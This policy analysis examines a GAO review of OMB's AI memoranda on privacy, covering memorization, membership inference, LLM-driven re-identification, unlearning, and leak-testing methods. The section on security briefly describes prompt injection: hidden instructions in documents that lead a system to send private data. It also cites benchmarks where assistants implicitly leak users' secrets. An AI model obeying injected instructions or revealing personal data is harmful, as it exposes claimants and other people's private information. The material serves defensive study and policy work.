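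Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, propose a clearer test of how detailed such guidance should be. Friedler worked on M-24-10 in the Biden White House. The two argue that the guidance must be detailed enough for agencies to act on it and for OMB to check their compliance, but general enough to cover uses as different as detecting invasive bullfrogs and assessing veterans' risk of suicide.

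By this test, the two areas with full ratings look weak. OMB would have trouble certifying that an agency had given enough priority to technical talent or put appropriate resources into privacy. It could much more easily check whether the senior privacy official took part in an AI purchase from the start, as M-25-22 requires. Yet GAO cited that requirement under best practices, which it rated only partial. The partial rating was reasonable because M-25-22 covers AI that agencies buy, not AI they build, but GAO did not look for similar omissions in the two areas it rated full.

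Friedler and Selbst's test also limits how much detail GAO can reasonably expect. A list of approved differential privacy software would be specific, but it would suit only some agencies and soon be out of date. Advice on when differential privacy is suitable, and what to check before relying on it, would last longer and apply more widely.

### What the ratings leave open

The partial ratings cover very different amounts of guidance. On best practices, OMB has set enforceable duties for contracts but left out AI that agencies develop themselves. On the trade-off between performance and privacy, GAO cited only general advice about measuring and monitoring performance, which it said could "potentially" help agencies assess trade-offs. GAO could fairly have rated that challenge "not addressed", so the absence of any such rating doesn't show that agencies have much help with it.

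GAO also assessed no agency except OMB, so its ratings would be the same whether an agency's own privacy staff had written good rules for testing AI on personal data or the agency had ignored OMB's advice on training. GAO noted that funding and other resources could affect how well agencies follow the guidance.

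## How can AI expose personal information, and does the guidance say so?

AI can expose personal information by repeating what a model learned in training, by linking scattered records to a name, or by inferring facts that nobody collected. The ten risks that GAO's panel identified cover all three, along with older problems such as weak security. OMB warns agencies that models can reveal their training data, but the warning appears in a passage on sharing code and models, and the instruction to update privacy policies does not refer to it. GAO's first finding is therefore right about the policy update, but it does not mean that OMB mentions no privacy risks.

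### Models that repeat their training data

A language model learns to predict text from a huge number of examples. It can learn some passages so well that it reproduces them word for word, even though it does not keep copies of them. Researchers call this memorization. If an agency trained a model on old disability claims, a user who typed the opening lines of a real letter might get back the rest, including the claimant's phone number.

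GAO's list has no separate entry for memorization. The closest entry is "improper disclosure", which GAO describes as AI revealing people's data when it infers more from raw data. This wording combines memorization and inference, which need different remedies. Deleting a record before training stops a model from memorizing it, but the model may still infer the same fact from other data.

More precise terms are available from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, distinguish several ways to get private information out of a system:

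- training data extraction: getting a model to output passages it has memorized
- membership inference: working out whether a particular record was in the training data
- attribute inference: working out a sensitive detail in the training data from other details the attacker already knows
- property inference: learning something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of people with a certain trait
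- data reconstruction: recovering individual records from published totals or from a trained model
- compromising connected resources: tricking a system into passing on private files that it can read.

Membership inference can expose sensitive information just by revealing that someone's record was in a model's training data. If an agency trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, anyone who learned that a neighbor's record was included would also learn the neighbor's diagnosis.

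Developers may not be able to eliminate memorization without making their models less accurate. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a model has to memorize some of its training examples to come close to the best possible accuracy. Larger models tend to be more susceptible to having memorized data extracted, and attackers can extract more of it if they already have some information.

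Two experiments from 2026 give different impressions of how much personal information models memorize. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) collected English web text containing 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers. They gave seven small open models the passage just before each detail and counted a leak only if the model produced the detail exactly. They repeated the test with the passages translated into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

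The models still produced some of the details, although a check of sampled translations found none online. Models with stronger multilingual abilities repeated more of the details they had leaked in English when tested in the other languages. Nazare and colleagues also cite earlier research in which facts deleted from a model in English typically survived in other languages. An agency that fixes a leak in English should therefore check that the fix also works in Spanish.

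*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much less memorization. The researchers tested three older models in 32 languages. The largest reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers when given the text that preceded them, and in most of these cases the prompt already contained much of the answer. For example, given Jane Doe's name and her employer's web address, a model can guess her email address without having seen it. When the researchers counted only prompts with few such hints, the success rate fell to nearly zero.

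A correct guess still exposes Jane Doe's address, and removing the address from the training data would not prevent that. But guessing probably does not explain all the leaks that Nazare and colleagues found. Recovery dropped sharply when they reworded the English passages without changing their meaning. If the models had only been guessing from names, the rewording should have mattered less.

Neither team tested a leading commercial model. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which researchers extracted training text from deployed commercial systems and, in some cases, nearly complete copyrighted books from open models. Models are more likely to memorize text that is repeated in their training data. A famous book probably appears there many times, while a benefit claim may appear only once, so the book extractions are weak evidence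 of how often a model would leak a claimant's file.

An agency could also miss leaks if it checks only for exact copies of a model's training data. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that how much a model repeats word for word does not necessarily predict what people can learn by questioning it. The paper also cites evidence that removing identifiers before training reduces leaks but may not eliminate them.

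Redacting files after training can also fail because the model may have memorized the redacted words. For example, an agency might train a model on complete case files and later publish redacted versions to be open about its data. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) describes this risk for companies and government agencies. Diffusion language models can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, so someone could use one to try to undo a redaction.

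### Linking records that have no names

Re-identification means working out whom an anonymous record describes, usually by matching it with another source. For example, an agency might publish a table of hospital visits without names but with each patient's postal area, birth date and sex. Over 80 years there are about 29,200 birth dates, so birth date and sex give about 58,400 combinations, far more than the number of residents if a postal area has 8,000 people.

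If residents are spread evenly across the combinations, the chance that none of the other 7,999 shares a particular resident's combination is:

(1 − 1/58,400)^7,999 ≈ 0.87

About 87% of residents therefore have a unique combination of these three details. Anyone with a list that includes names and the same details, such as some voter rolls, could identify the people in many of the rows.

Latanya Sweeney's well-known estimate for the whole US population was also 87% (cited in Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*). The exact match is partly luck, because the result depends on the area's population. With 30,000 residents, the same calculation gives about 60%.

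The agency could publish only the year of birth, which would leave 160 combinations, each shared by about 50 residents on average. The federal agency that runs Medicare withholds any figure based on fewer than 11 patients. *PrivMeSA* (2026), a paper on medical AI, uses that rule as its threshold for re-identification. A group of 50 looks fairly safe by that standard.

But suppose the agency also publishes the doctors' notes with the names removed. The attacker uses a language model to search the notes and learns that one patient drives a school bus and has twins. If each fact is true of one resident in 50, and the two are unrelated, there is a 98% chance that nobody else in the group of 50 fits both. The attacker still needs another source that links those facts to a name, but a social media profile might be enough.

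Lermen and colleagues tested how well AI can identify people from ordinary text. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. An AI agent with web search received a description of each user based on their posts, with names, links and other direct identifiers removed. It correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

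In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with the right accounts among about 89,000 on the forum. When they restricted the system's answers so that 99% would be correct, it found 45.1% of the matches. An older method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

The people in these tests had not hidden their identities, so they were probably easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous. But the larger test used GPT-5.2, which newer models now outperform. A third test comes closer to an agency's situation. Anthropic had published partially redacted interviews with scientists about their use of AI, and the agent appears to have correctly identified 9 of the 33 who discussed their past research, though the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

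Lermen and colleagues argue that AI has mainly made identification cheaper, because a skilled investigator could already have used the same clues. Cost matters because, under OMB's definition of PII, agencies must assess the risk that someone could identify a person. An agency might have judged a release safe in 2016 because identifying anyone would have taken hours of skilled work. It could reach a different conclusion now that an attempt costs a few dollars.

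Unusual wording creates a similar problem, because someone can search for a distinctive phrase and find the original document. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (Lison and Anderson, 2025) describes a defense that finds phrases occurring in only a few documents and uses a language model to reword them.

### Inferring facts that nobody collected

AI can infer private facts about a person even when an agency has protected every sensitive field in its files. GAO covers this partly under improper disclosure and partly under data aggregation, which means combining pieces of information to learn more than any one of them contains. GAO's example is China's social credit system. A more ordinary example would be a benefits office that uses a claimant's address changes, prescriptions and online posts to infer that their marriage has ended.

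In 2024, Staab and colleagues found that language models could infer personal attributes from 520 real Reddit profiles without relying on memorized text, according to *SPARC* (2026). *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers attributes such as age, income and occupation from ordinary posts. It succeeded 86.7% of the time on one benchmark and 84.6% on another. The first benchmark consists of comments that AI agents wrote for invented people, but its creators checked conclusions drawn from it against real data.

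Khan and colleagues' system also cites the posts behind more than 98% of its predictions. An agency could use the same approach defensively, to find the few sentences in a document that expose someone's personal information.

An AI assistant can also reveal a secret without any attack. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, October 2026) tested five recent models by giving them notes about invented users, each set containing signs of one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, pregnancy or financial distress. The models then answered routine messages on the user's behalf, for example about a hotel booking. A separate model read only the message and the reply, and guessed the user's secret. The benchmark covers 950 combinations of user, secret and task.

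The researchers told the models to protect the users' privacy. The three best performers, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, Anthropic's Sonnet-5.5 and Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, stated the secret outright in less than 1% of cases. But the guessing model identified it within three guesses in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases respectively. These figures exclude guesses that would have been right anyway, which the researchers estimated from replies by models that had not seen the sensitive notes.

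One reply might hint at diabetes without naming it by asking for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The researchers counted only tasks that the models could complete without giving such clues. They recorded a leak if any of five replies revealed the secret, so the leak rate for a single reply would be lower.

The filter meant to keep diagnoses out of summaries of disability claims has the same weakness. It could remove the word "diabetes" but leave in a sentence about storing insulin. An agency that tested the filter by searching for disease names would wrongly conclude that it had worked.

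AI can infer more about a person by combining information from many sources. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that typically starts with only a name and an affiliation, then searches for public traces of the person. Within ten minutes and for less than $3 each, it produced profiles that were more than 90% accurate, meaning that the facts in them were correct, not that the profiles were complete. Much of this information was already public, but the people profiled had not published it in one place.

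### Reusing data and failing to remove it

Secondary use is using data for a purpose other than the original one. GAO's panel gave the example of a provider that collects health data to care for patients, then uses it to train AI for something else. People may also agree to one use of a DNA sample and later find that someone has used AI to identify them from it or to predict criminal behavior. Agencies could reuse data without AI, but AI gives them more reasons to, because an old archive of letters can become training data. The Privacy Act's exception for routine uses may permit some of this reuse.

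Removing one person's data from a model trained on the archive is difficult because each record slightly changes many of the numbers that determine the model's output. There is no single row to delete, as there would be in a database. GAO calls this risk "data persistence".

Vassilev and colleagues describe two ways to make a model "unlearn" a record. An agency can retrain the model without the record, either from scratch or from a saved earlier version, which offers a strong guarantee but can be expensive. It can also adjust the existing model to reduce the record's influence, which is cheaper but less reliable. Researchers have extracted information that a model had supposedly unlearned.

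Correcting a record, like deleting it, may not change a model already trained on it. If a claimant gets the agency to correct a wrong diagnosis in a file, for example, the model may keep repeating the error. Information can also persist in copies elsewhere. Chen and colleagues describe cases in which AI services still showed profiles of people, including phone numbers, after the original posts had been deleted.

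### Wider access and weaker security

GAO lists wider access and poor security as separate risks, and access can widen without a security failure. Suppose an agency has always let its caseworkers open any claim file, but finding something in the files took hours. With an AI search tool, a curious caseworker could ask which claimants in a certain town have HIV and get an answer in seconds, with no change to their formal permissions. GAO's panel was also concerned about outsiders, such as data brokers and foreign adversaries.

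Connecting a model to an agency's files creates new security problems. According to Vassilev and colleagues, users who ask a model for database rows it was only supposed to summarize can sometimes get them. An attacker can also hide instructions in a document or web page that the system will read. If the system follows them, it may send the attacker private information. A benefits agency is especially exposed to this attack because it has to read documents from strangers.

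GAO cites a 2025 IBM report in which 13% of the organizations studied reported breaches of AI models or applications. Of those, 97% lacked proper access controls for AI. GAO gives no comparable figure for organizations without a breach. If nearly all of them also lacked such controls, the 97% would be weak evidence of what caused the breaches.

### False statements and hidden decisions

AI can also harm people by producing false information about them. GAO's list includes deliberate fakes and "hallucinations", which are plausible but false outputs. It is debatable whether a false statement is a privacy problem or simply an error, but an output can be both. Vassilev and colleagues note that models sometimes reveal a real personal detail and attribute it to the wrong person. If the claims model put one claimant's diagnosis in another's summary, it would disclose the first claimant's diagnosis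 and give false information about the second.

The last two risks on the list concern what people can find out. An agency may use someone's data in AI without giving them notice or control, or make a decision with a model that nobody can explain to the person affected. Both can happen without a data leak. For example, if a fraud score uses a claimant's old address, the claimant can't point out the mistake without knowing the score exists.

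### What OMB says about the ten risks

GAO's first finding is that the guidance does not specify privacy risks. GAO says OMB acknowledges this in section 7 of M-25-21, which explains how to think about AI risk. Section 7 does leave out some privacy risks, but fewer than GAO implies.

Vought defines risks from the use of AI as risks to the safety, fairness, transparency or lawfulness of a decision or action, among other qualities. He lists seven factors that can cause or worsen these risks, including inaccurate outputs. He then notes that the definition leaves out some risks, such as those to the privacy, security and confidentiality of data used to train AI or given to it as input.

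GAO shortens this to "risks related to privacy", which makes the exclusion sound broader than it is. Vought excludes risks to the data that goes into a model. His definition would still cover an agency that used AI to infer someone's illness and then unlawfully denied them a benefit because of it. But the definition covers only risks that affect decisions or actions, so it would not cover a chatbot that revealed a claimant's phone number to a stranger if no decision depended on it.

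The warning about training data comes much earlier, in section 2(b)(iii). Vought tells agencies to assess the risks of AI models because the models "may reveal sensitive details of the data used to develop them". In a footnote, he adds that these risks differ by model and agencies should not assume a model poses the same privacy risks as its training data. This advice is sound and consistent with the experiments on memorization. GAO cites the footnote when it discusses how agencies evaluate models, but not when it explains its first finding.

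The table compares GAO's ten risks with the closest provisions in OMB's two AI memoranda.

| Risk on GAO's list | Closest provision | How well it covers the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Improper disclosure | Models may reveal details of their training data | Covers memorization but not inference |
| Re-identification | None | Not covered |
| Data aggregation | None | Not covered |
| Secondary use | Contracts should limit vendors' use of agency data for training | Covers vendors but not agencies |
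| Data persistence | Vendors may keep agency data only when reasonably necessary | Covers vendors, but not removing data from a model |
| Wider access | Contracts should protect data from unauthorized disclosure | Covers vendors but not agency staff |
| Weak security | Agencies must update cybersecurity policies and plan for security risks | Covered in general terms |
| Deceptive or inaccurate outputs | Inaccurate or misleading outputs can create risks | Covered, but not as a privacy risk |
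| Use of data without notice or control | Agencies must publish an inventory of AI uses | Gives general information, not individual notice |
| Opaque decisions | OMB's definition of AI risk includes transparency | Covered in general terms |

OMB therefore says something relevant to eight of the ten risks, though often not about privacy. It misses re-identification and aggregation, which are among the risks that recent models have made much easier to exploit. M-25-21 encourages some of the conditions for them. Vought tells agencies in a footnote to build the capacity to "maximize appropriate access to" and share their data, and to explore the use of publicly available information. He limits this to appropriate uses but does not warn that combining data sets can identify people or reveal new facts about them. GAO could have used this passage to strengthen its finding.

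GAO's finding is accurate as worded. The clause on updating policies names no privacy risks and does not refer to the warning in section 2(b)(iii). In it, OMB encourages agencies to favor models "built with less data", which could give the models less personal information to memorize, but does not present this as a privacy measure. A privacy official would have to read the rest of the memorandum closely to find one clear warning and several partial ones.

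### OMB's best defense, and Recommendation 1

OMB has not explained the omission, but it could reasonably point out that Vought left general privacy policy in force. Privacy officials already know that stolen records cause harm and that combining records can identify people. Repeating this in every memorandum on a new technology would lengthen the guidance, and the versions might eventually conflict.

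GAO replies that the risks of AI "are in many ways unique". Its two examples, both from NIST, are that training data can change over time in ways that affect how well a system works, and that complex systems make failures hard to detect. These do not help much here because they are mainly about reliability rather than privacy.

The experiments support GAO's position better than OMB's. Deleting a record from a database does not remove it from a model that has memorized it. A reply can reveal a diagnosis without containing any word a filter would catch. Re-identification is an old risk, but an official who still assumes it takes hours of expert work will misjudge it. OMB's defense is much stronger for weak security and secondary use, where AI mostly adds to problems general policy already covers. That defense would justify a short list of AI privacy risks, but not omitting the list.

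In Recommendation 1, GAO says OMB's director should "specify examples of known privacy-related risks" for agencies to consider when they update their AI policies. GAO does not ask for a complete list or for a remedy for each risk.

OMB could start from the taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues published in March 2025, shortly before OMB issued M-25-21. However, the taxonomy covers only attacks, so it leaves out an agency's own reuse of data, a lack of notice, and the accidental clues that Huang and colleagues measured. OMB could instead copy GAO's ten risks, but GAO combines memorization and inference in one entry. Agencies would get more from a list that separated the two and gave an example of each from their own work, such as a claim summary that mentions insulin.

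Such a list would come too late for the first round of policy updates, which were due three months before GAO published its report. It could still help with later revisions and with AI impact assessments.

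## What is missing on testing, storing and building AI that holds personal data?

Agencies lack practical direction on how to test AI without exposing people's data, keep sensitive records out of a model, build AI in-house, and measure leaks. GAO rated OMB's guidance "partially addressed" on all four, and those ratings are justified, although GAO overlooked some relevant provisions. In Recommendation 2, GAO asks OMB to issue guidance or arrange "additional information sharing" on these four problems and four others it rated the same way. OMB could therefore meet the recommendation by circulating a good test procedure, without writing another memorandum.

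### Testing a model without exposing the data

An agency that wants to test whether its claims model ever puts one claimant's diagnosis in another's summary needs files that contain diagnoses and a list of which claimant has which diagnosis. That list is as sensitive as the files. If the model leaks a diagnosis during the test, the transcript will contain it and may go to engineers and auditors who have never had a reason to open a claim file.

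OMB did not write its advice on testing with this problem in mind. For high-impact AI, Vought requires agencies that cannot inspect a vendor's model to use other methods, such as querying the service and observing the outputs, or giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. Both can expose personal information. Querying a model that runs on the vendor's servers sends the vendor every real claim a tester types in, and the second method gives it the whole test set.

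In M-25-22, Vought tells agencies that run independent evaluations of AI they have bought to withhold the test data from the vendor and to make it closely resemble what the system will handle in use. That is hard to reconcile with giving the vendor the test data. However, the memorandum lets vendors do the testing "when most appropriate", if the agency monitors them closely and gets detailed results.

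M-25-21 probably keeps test data from vendors to make the tests reliable, since it warns that a vendor who trains on the data can make a model look more accurate than it is. Claimants benefit only as a side effect, and the advice to make test data realistic gives agencies a reason to use real claims.

M-25-22 also tells agencies to consider creating a testing environment on their own networks. This is the closest OMB comes to a solution, but GAO does not mention it in its rating. A vendor's model running inside a closed part of the agency's network could process realistic files without the vendor seeing them. The partial rating is still fair, because some vendors will refuse to hand over a model, and OMB does not explain who may use the environment or what should happen to the transcripts.

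Synthetic data, meaning invented records that imitate real ones, avoids much of the difficulty. The agency could invent 500 claimants, give each an unusual diagnosis, and check whether any of those diagnoses appear in another claimant's summary. The list of diagnoses to look for would then contain no real person's information. But invented letters tend to be tidier than real ones, so a filter might pass this test and then miss a diagnosis in the middle of a rambling doctor's letter. If the agency used a model trained on real claims to write the invented ones, it would also have to check that they contained no real details.

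Testers also can't use invented claimants to find out whether a model trained on real claims will reveal information about real people. That requires comparing the model's outputs with the real files, but a program inside the closed environment could do this instead of a person and report only totals. The testers could learn, for example, that 14 of 10,000 prompts had produced a real phone number, without seeing any of the phone numbers.

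Usable guidance could put these methods in order. Agencies would start with synthetic records and use real ones only for questions that synthetic records cannot answer. Tests with real records would run in a closed environment, with few testers and a date for deleting the transcripts. Agencies would not send real claims to a vendor's service before signing a contract that covers those claims.

GAO's own advice to auditors does not fill the gap. Its 2021 AI accountability framework includes a privacy check in which auditors review an agency's security and privacy assessments to see whether they identify problems and whether the agency promptly fixed them. This review would catch an ignored warning but not a leak that nobody had tested for. Marisol Cruz Cain, the GAO director responsible for the 2026 report, said in July 2026 that the government still lacked guidance on auditing AI models for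 privacy. She hoped NIST or another agency would publish a way to evaluate them, MeriTalk reported.

GAO's panel proposed shared test facilities, like those of the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, with privacy experts taking part. This would help small agencies most, since few could build their own closed environment. The panel also suggested red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, but warned that they usually look for security flaws and may miss subtler privacy problems.

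NIST has since built a service with a similar design for a different purpose. It grades models' performance in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), so developers can't train on the test beforehand. A privacy test run the same way would also have that advantage.

### Keeping records separable from a model

Deleting a claim from a database is easy because the claim has its own row. Some simple statistics can also "forget" exactly. If an agency knows that the average of *n* payments is *m*, it can remove a payment *x* and get the new average without looking at the others:

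(*nm* − *x*) / (*n* − 1)

No such shortcut exists for a large neural network, the kind of model behind modern chatbots. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts them in small steps, which in simplified form look like this:

new parameters = old parameters − *s* × *g*(record, old parameters)

Here *s* is a small step size, and *g* is the change in each parameter that would most increase the model's error on that record, so subtracting *g* reduces the error. Because *g* depends on the old parameters as well as the record, each record alters the effect of every later record. Undoing one claim's step would therefore leave its influence on all the later steps.

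GAO credits OMB for telling agencies to plan for "data traceability", the ability to track and audit the data sets they use for AI. An agency needs to know that a file went into a model before it can remove it, but traceability alone does not make the file removable. GAO found nothing in the guidance about storing data so that agencies can separate the sensitive part, or about isolating that part from people who should not see it.

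Vought also requires agencies to share the AI code they develop, including model weights, with the rest of the government. GAO does not discuss this provision, but it makes the gap more serious. One exception applies when sharing would create an "identifiable risk" to individual privacy. Agencies can't search model weights for personal data the way they can find and delete a column of diagnoses in a spreadsheet, and OMB offers no test for deciding whether the exception applies.

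The best time to separate the data is before training. An agency can leave the most sensitive files out altogether, or it can divide its archive into, say, 20 parts, train a small model on each, and combine their answers. Removing one person's record then means retraining one model, about 5% of the work. The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If 20 people with records scattered at random ask for deletion at the same time, the expected share of models that need retraining is:

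1 − (19/20)^20 ≈ 64%

Each small model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which may make it less accurate. This might be acceptable for a fraud score, but it suits language models much less, because they need so much text.

For many uses, the agency doesn't need to train a model on its records. When a caseworker asks a question, the software can search the files and pass the relevant passages to a general-purpose model, which uses them in its answer without changing its parameters. The agency can then delete a record much as it would from a database, as long as it also clears the search index, logs and saved conversations.

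How well this arrangement, called retrieval, protects privacy depends on where the agency puts its access controls. The software should check the caseworker's permissions before passing anything to the model. Giving the model every file and instructing it to keep some confidential is much weaker, because users can sometimes get a model to output material it was given. Even a good permissions check would not stop the curious caseworker in the previous section, who was allowed to open every file. The agency would have to limit caseworkers to their assigned claims or review their searches.

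If a model has already been trained on records that the agency must remove, the remaining option is machine unlearning. Vassilev and colleagues and Nazare and colleagues describe research showing that cheaper alternatives to retraining can leave information that people can still extract. A plausible explanation is that these methods often block one way of getting the information without removing it, so a model that refuses to give a phone number may still contain it.

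NIST is revising its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI. A draft published on 9 November 2026 focuses on attacks on AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions, and on ways to limit the damage. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

OMB could give useful advice before unlearning methods improve. It could tell agencies not to train models on records they may later have to correct or delete if retrieval would work instead. When training is necessary, the agency could list the records used for each version, save a copy of the model from before it was trained on any sensitive data, and schedule regular retraining. After removing a record, the agency could test the removal by trying to extract the record from the model.

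### Rules for AI that agencies build themselves

M-25-22 covers only AI that agencies acquire, and GAO found no equivalent rules, norms or best practices for AI that agencies develop internally.

The gap is a little narrower than this suggests. M-25-21 applies to AI that agencies develop as well as AI they buy, so a high-impact system built in-house still needs testing and an AI impact assessment. The E-Government Act also requires a PIA before an agency develops technology that handles identifiable information. But OMB's contract rules have no AI-specific counterpart for an agency's own data scientists. Those rules let a vendor keep agency data only when reasonably necessary, for example, and require the agency to involve its privacy official before asking for bids.

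An in-house team may find it easier than a vendor to get a copy of the whole archive, and there is no contract negotiation to make anyone ask what the team will do with it afterwards. This weakens an argument that OMB could make and that has some merit, which is that vendors need written limits because they have their own commercial interests, while federal employees already work under the Privacy Act and Circular A-130.

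Many projects also combine buying and building. An agency might buy a general model and then have its own staff fine-tune it, which means training it further on the agency's claims. M-25-22 covers the purchase, but fine-tuning has the least guidance, and that is the step at which the model could memorize claimants' details.

NIST has three documents that could help:

| Document | Current version | Use for in-house AI |
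|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | 1.0, January 2023; revision in progress | Treats privacy as one feature of trustworthy AI |
| Privacy Framework | 1.0, January 2020; 1.1 still a draft on 5 November 2026 | Helps organizations manage privacy risk; the draft adds a section on AI |
| Catalog of security and privacy controls (SP 800-53) | Revision 5, September 2020 | Lists safeguards for information systems, including AI |

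Both frameworks are voluntary and are being revised. NIST says on its *AI RMF 1.0* page that the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these is a privacy topic, so the revision need not weaken the framework's treatment of privacy, but the instruction doesn't call for strengthening it either.

Version 1.1 of NIST's Privacy Framework is late. When NIST (2025) released the draft in April 2025, it expected to finish that year. In early 2026, NIST (2026) wrote that the final version was "coming soon in 2026". It had not appeared by 5 November, according to Centraleyes' *NIST Privacy Framework 1.1* (2026), a guide from a compliance software company. Jones Day's *NIST Updates Its Privacy Framework to Address AI* (2025) describes the draft's section on AI, which covers problems such as bias in AI-assisted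 decisions and deepfakes that infringe people's rights to their likeness. NIST recommends using the Privacy Framework with the AI Risk Management Framework.

The control catalog is more concrete but general. GAO's example of how it deals with AI is a malicious software control that describes using AI to detect such software. That control does not address personal information inside a model.

NIST is writing "overlays" that adapt the catalog to particular uses of AI. The first covers using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as fraud scoring, and was only an annotated outline in January 2026 (NIST, 2026). A mapping of the controls to practices for AI developers was also pending that month, according to NIST (2025). NIST has since renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, but says its purpose is still to secure systems. Security controls can keep an intruder away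 from a model, but they don't stop the model from giving an authorized caseworker the wrong claimant's phone number.

These documents could help an agency organize its work and choose safeguards, but they aren't the clear rules GAO wants. NIST says organizations may borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions" as they like from the overlays and the playbook for the AI framework. Neither of OMB's AI memoranda mentions the two frameworks. OMB could make parts of them compulsory by citing them, though citing an unfinished draft would make little sense.

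A simpler start would be to apply the rules for vendors to the agency's own teams. The privacy official would join a project while the team was still deciding what data to use. The team would keep only the data it needed and get written approval before reusing it for another model. Someone outside the team would hold the test data. OMB has already worked out most of these ideas for contracts, so the guidance could be short.

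### Measuring how much a model leaks

OMB encourages agencies to measure how well AI performs and lets them reward vendors for good results. GAO found that OMB does not identify any measures of AI's effects on privacy. Without such measures, an agency can require a vendor to "protect personal information" but will struggle to tell whether the vendor has done so.

One possible measure uses planted records. Before training, the agency adds records for 1,000 invented claimants to the data, each with a random nine-digit number. Afterwards, a tester gives the model the beginning of each invented record. The extraction rate is the share of the 1,000 records for which the model completes the number correctly.

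The random numbers solve a problem in some memorization experiments, where a model could guess an email address from a person's name and employer. A model has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing a random nine-digit number in one attempt, so even a single success is strong evidence that it memorized the record. Using invented people also avoids the testing problem described above, because no real person's privacy is at risk.

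A score of zero would not prove the model is safe. If the true extraction rate for such records is *p*, the chance of seeing no leaks in 1,000 is (1 − *p*)^1,000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so an agency with a score of zero can be reasonably confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. In an archive of 2 million similar claims, a rate just under that could still expose the data of about 6,000 people.

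The result also depends on how many times the tester tries to extract a record. A record with a 0.1% chance of leaking in any one attempt has about a 63% chance of leaking at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. Two agencies could therefore test the same model correctly and report very different leak rates. A useful standard would have to set the number of attempts, the types of prompts, and how many times each planted record appears in the training data, because models are more likely to memorize repeated text.

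An average can also hide serious harm. Suppose an attacker tries membership inference on a list of 20,000 people, half of whom were in the training data. The attacker names 200 people as members and is right about 198. If the attacker labels everyone else a non-member, the attack is correct for 51% of the list, barely better than chance. Yet it has exposed 198 people with 99% confidence. A good metric should therefore show how many people an attacker can identify as members with near certainty, alongside the overall accuracy.

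Neither measure would detect a reply that hints at diabetes by asking for a refrigerator. That needs a different test, such as the guessing test by Huang and colleagues. One reason no standard metric exists is that leaks take many forms. Another is that a fixed public test would soon lose its value, because a vendor could filter out the known planted records and still leave real ones exposed. Agencies also can't plant records in a commercial model that is already trained, but they can plant them in the files they use for fine-tuning or retrieval.

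The panel thought that NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, should develop standard metrics for AI's effects on privacy and subsidize outside auditors. OMB may also expect someone else to develop the metrics, since both of its AI memoranda say that developing government-wide metrics is outside their scope. Subsidizing auditors makes sense because a vendor has little reason to test its own model thoroughly.

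An agency could already put a limit on leaks of personal data in a contract. M-25-22 encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version of an AI system, or return to the old version if the new one fails. The standard could be a maximum extraction rate in a test the agency runs. But each agency would have to design its own test and choose its own limit, so a vendor with contracts at ten agencies might have to meet ten different standards.

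## Which tools can protect the data, and what do they cost in accuracy?

Encryption and tokenization can protect files with little loss of accuracy, but they don't stop a model from revealing what it has learned. Differential privacy limits what a model or a published statistic reveals about any one person, but it makes the results less accurate, especially for small groups and rare facts. GAO rated OMB's guidance "partially addressed" on both protective technology and the trade-off between privacy and performance. Both gaps are real, and OMB could partly fill the gap on technology by pointing agencies to guidelines that NIST published in March 2025.

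### What OMB offers on tools and trade-offs

OMB's memo M-25-21 requires large agencies to plan the infrastructure for AI, from development and testing to monitoring. GAO credits OMB for this and for its advice on software and computing power, but computing power does not keep a model from leaking private data. The memo names no tools for protecting sensitive data.

Vought encourages agencies to test AI they have bought in real-world conditions. M-25-22 adds performance-based contracts, in which the agency specifies the results it wants and checks whether the vendor delivers them. These tests can show how well a system works, but they show how much a privacy measure reduces accuracy only if someone runs them with and without it. OMB doesn't suggest that comparison or list any factors for weighing the results.

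GAO's panel thought these tools could greatly reduce accuracy in health and finance, where a model often needs accurate and intimate information to make useful predictions. The panel suggested letting people opt in, but a model trained only on volunteers may work badly for the kinds of people who rarely volunteer.

### Encryption and tokenization

Encryption scrambles data so that a thief who copies, say, a database of disability claims can't read it without the key. Decryption restores the original data exactly, so encryption doesn't reduce accuracy.

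However, a model normally has to process claims unencrypted, and its answers are unencrypted too. If it puts one claimant's diagnosis in another's summary, the caseworker will see it even if the agency encrypted both files. GAO's panel warned that encryption does not address inference. More advanced methods can process data without decrypting it, which hides the claims from the company running the servers. These methods are much slower, and whoever decrypts the answer still learns everything it reveals.

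Tokenization replaces a sensitive value with a random stand-in and stores the list that matches the two somewhere safer. These tokens are unrelated to the pieces of words, also called tokens, that language models process. The model that summarizes claims doesn't need Social Security numbers, so replacing them should not make its summaries worse.

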